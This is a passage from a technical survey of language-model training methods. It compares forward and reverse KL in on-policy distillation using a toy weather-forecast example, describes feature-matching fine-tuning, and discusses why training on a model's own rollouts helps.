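2. The teacher processes the finished response in a single parallel pass and returns the probability it gives to each token.
3. The program computes a reward for each token, log π<sub>T</sub> − log π<sub>θ</sub>.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones.

In this example, the forecaster is the teacher and gives "snow" a probability of 0.2 after "heavy", while the student gives it 0.02. The reward is 2.30 if the student writes "heavy snow" and −0.20 if it writes "heavy rain". The student's average reward after "heavy" is −0.153, which is the negative of the reverse KL at that prefix.

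This common update weights each token only by its own reward, so it does not follow the gradient of the sequence-level loss. On average, it lowers the KL at each prefix as if the prefixes were fixed. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) derives the exact gradient, which weights each token by its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. In the example, an average penalty of 0.153 follows "heavy" and none follows "light", so the exact gradient would also make "heavy" less likely, whereas the common update does not change its probability.

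The usual form of on-policy distillation therefore has no term for how a token affects later prefixes, the same omission that critics object to in next-token likelihood. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* calls the token-level approach myopic for this reason. On-policy distillation does correct predictions at the prefixes the student reaches, and it avoids most of the noise in the coin-toss example.

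The direction of the KL changes which errors the student corrects first. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradient for each token's logit. Under the forward KL, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Under the reverse KL, it is the student's probability times the difference between the log-ratio at that token and the KL at that prefix. The table shows the resulting push on the logit in three cases. A positive number makes the token more likely. In the last case, the teacher and the student each split the remaining probability equally between "heavy" and "light".

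| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" after "heavy" | 0.2 | 0.02 | +0.18 | +0.049 |
| "snow" after "heavy" | 0.2 | 0.000002 | +0.20 | +0.00002 |
| "severe" as the first word | 0.000001 | 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.091 |

The reverse KL is nine times as strong as the forward KL at removing a word the teacher would almost never use. But it barely teaches the student to write a word the student has almost ruled out, a weakness *LEAF-OPD* (2026) also derives. Sampling makes this worse, since the student would write "snow" after "heavy" only once in 500,000 attempts. In *LEAF-OPD*'s experiments, the forward KL worked better when the teacher gave useful guidance only on early tokens. The paper suggests that both directions may work after supervised fine-tuning, when guidance is available throughout the text.

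With several teachers, the forward and reverse KL produce quite different students. Suppose one teacher forecasts "heavy rain" or "light rain" equally often, and another forecasts "light rain" or "light snow" equally often. A student trained with the forward KL forecasts all three, with "light rain" half the time, while one trained with the reverse KL forecasts only "light rain". *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that, in general, a student trained with the reverse KL never gives a response that any one of its teachers would never give.

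On-policy training is not always much better than training on fixed texts. Dhakal and colleagues, for example, nearly matched MiniLLM without using any student text. On-policy training is also slower. Sampling a batch took longer than a likelihood update at every model size that Wulfmeier and colleagues timed, and distillation adds the teacher's pass over the sampled text.

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student rather than a larger one, but it receives extra information. *Search-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sibling Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (Pan, 2026) applies this to a system that recommends products by generating their codes token by token. Because the system uses beam search, Pan trains on the prefixes the search visits and prioritizes those the search is close to discarding. The teacher's only advantage over the student is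 its extra input, so it can be wrong about an unusual prefix for the same reasons as the student.

### Matching features of the reference text

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, need neither a teacher nor a checker. They use the reference text, but they compare it with the model's output as a whole instead of token by token. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}[\phi(x,\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}[\phi(x,y)]\,\Big\|^{2}$$

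The features φ are the internal activations of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, given the prompt and the response. The loss is zero when the model's outputs have the same average features as real responses.

For each prompt, the model writes *n* short continuations, and each receives a reward with two terms. The first is twice the inner product of the continuation's features with those of the reference, which favours continuations that resemble the reference. The second subtracts twice the average inner product with the other continuations' features, which penalises continuations that resemble each other. Training uses REINFORCE updates on these rewards as well as the ordinary log loss. One reference per prompt is enough because the reference enters the reward linearly, so its randomness averages out over the data.

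Suppose the only feature is whether a forecast contains "snow". The forecaster mentions snow 35% of the time, and a student that underuses the word after "heavy" mentions it 26% of the time. A continuation with "snow" has an average reward of 2 × 0.35 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.18, and one without it has a reward of zero, so training makes the student mention snow more often. The reward falls to zero when the student's frequency reaches 35%, whereas a fixed reward for mentioning snow would keep raising the frequency past that point.

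The example also shows why the features matter. The model that scheduled sampling produces at ε = 0 also mentions snow 35% of the time, so its loss on this feature is zero even though it mentions snow after the wrong words. Jelassi and colleagues state that the true distribution is the only minimum if the features are rich enough.

They also used the loss to measure the gap between a model's outputs and reference solutions at different lengths. The model was Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on programming questions in the ordinary supervised way. The gap grew steadily as the outputs got longer. They interpret this as a calibration failure caused by the model drifting as it generates, and cite a 2019 finding that the entropy of a model's next-token distribution rises along its own text. As with the simulated stock-exchange orders, growth with length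 is weak evidence of exposure bias, because the measurement does not compare true prefixes with generated ones. Arora's thesis also found that entropy stayed within a narrow band when a model sampled at random, so the rise may depend on the model.

Jelassi and colleagues used the same programming questions to compare supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests, and feature matching.

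| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new programming problems | Lowest of the three | Higher | As high or higher |
| Log loss on held-out reference text | Higher than feature matching | Rises above the untrained model's | Lowest |
| Feature gap | Roughly flat during training | Worse than before training | Smallest at every length |

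Reinforcement learning and feature matching both train on the model's own outputs, but they move its distribution in opposite directions, so using rollouts is not enough to reduce drift. A test-based reward does not measure how closely programs resemble human ones, so a rising log loss need not be a fault if the user only wants working code.

The rollouts in these experiments were only 8 tokens long, so the model was never trained to continue long stretches of its own text, but the feature gap shrank at every length. Either small early deviations cause most of the later drift, or the features improve the model in ways that have little to do with exposure bias. Replacing the model's continuations with another model's text, while keeping the same features, would help distinguish these explanations.

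Feature matching also works where no tests exist. On raw Python files from GitHub, it substantially outperformed supervised fine-tuning. It also improved results on other programming languages, where supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The gains held for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### What rollouts add without new expert information

A model's rollouts contain no information about the expert beyond what was in the training data, because the model learned from that data. Qiu and colleagues offer the best evidence on why rollouts can still help, since all their retrievers used the same labels. Half the training states in each run were correct histories, and only the other half differed between runs.

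| Other half of the training states | Questions with every passage in the top five |
|---|---|
| More correct histories | 44.6% |
| Correct histories with plausible wrong passages inserted | 47.9% |
| The retriever's own histories, collected once | 48.4% |
| The retriever's own histories, collected anew in each round | 50.5% |

Artificial mistakes gave more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from training on any mistakes at all. The rest seems to come from updating those mistakes as the retriever changes. But each figure comes from a single training run. Over five runs with other random seeds, the full method averaged 49.3%, less than one point above the result for histories collected once. The evidence for fresh histories is stronger on a harder benchmark with chains of three to five passages. There, the full method found every passage in the chain within its top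 ten results for 28.0% of questions, compared with 22.7% for histories collected once, and it averaged 29.6% over five runs.

The retrieval labels follow a rule that applies to every state, but teacher forcing uses it only after correct histories. Rollouts supply other states where the rule can be applied. An archive of human text contains no such rule, so rollouts can teach the model to avoid "severe", which the forecaster never writes, but not what should follow that word. GAIL has the same limitation.

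Maximum likelihood also penalises "severe", because any probability assigned to it is taken from real forecasts. The penalty is weak, though, since giving the word a probability of 1% adds only 0.01 to the average log loss. A method that samples the word and penalises it directly can impose a much larger penalty, as the reverse KL did in the earlier table. With unlimited data and capacity, both methods would eventually remove the word, so the difference matters when training is short or the model is too small to correct all its errors.
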